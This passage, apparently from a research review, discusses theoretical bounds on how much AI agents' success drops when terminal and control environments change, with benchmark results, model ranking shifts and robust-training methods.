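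Singh and colleagues don't report that probability, but the bound implies a minimum for it. On Endless Terminals, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell by 49.2 points, so at least 49.2 per cent of its runs in the original environments, averaged over the tasks, must have met a changed result. The true share may be much higher, because the bound counts every such run as lost, while an agent that meets an error can recover.

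Much of the difference between models comes from how well they recover after the environment changes. The agents often saw evidence of the change, but the weaker ones tended to repeat the failed approach and give up early. Telling them what had changed restored a substantial part of the lost performance. Singh and colleagues also trained agents on changed environments, which improved their performance on both new changed tasks and the original ones.

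These drops are larger than ordinary software updates would probably cause, because the pipeline looks for changes that break a working approach. They also depend on the approach used in the successful runs, which came from GPT-5.5.

### Prediction, ranking and training

The losses in these studies are well below the bounds, but a bound of 100 points would be consistent with any result. The calculations above therefore show that the bounds overestimate the losses, but not whether larger bounds go with larger losses. The Frozen Lake experiment is better evidence that they do, because the bound and the measured error fell together, though that problem has only 16 squares. These studies did not test whether a bound changes with the gap in a large control task or in work at a terminal.

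A bound based only on the distance between environments subtracts the same penalty from every policy, so it can't predict changes in their ranking. On the original Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini solved 75.9 per cent and Kimi-2.6 solved 73.8 per cent, but on the changed tasks GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.6 per cent and Kimi-2.6 solved 61.4 per cent. An occupancy-weighted bound gives each agent its own penalty, which would be easy to estimate with AGNI's paired tasks by counting how often each agent's original runs rely on what changed. That count wouldn't measure the ability to recover, which seems to matter most here.

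The bounds have been more useful as a source of training methods. Choosing environments by their distance from the worst case, keeping an adversary close to ordinary traffic, and making answers consistent across prompts all beat their main baselines on most measures, as did WAKER and mutual distillation on Procgen. In each case, though, the algorithm controls a substitute for the quantity in the theorem, such as a tuned distance between parameters, a divergence between word probabilities, or the disagreement among several networks. The gains support using these substitutes as training objectives, but they don't show how much return a particular policy will lose in a new environment.
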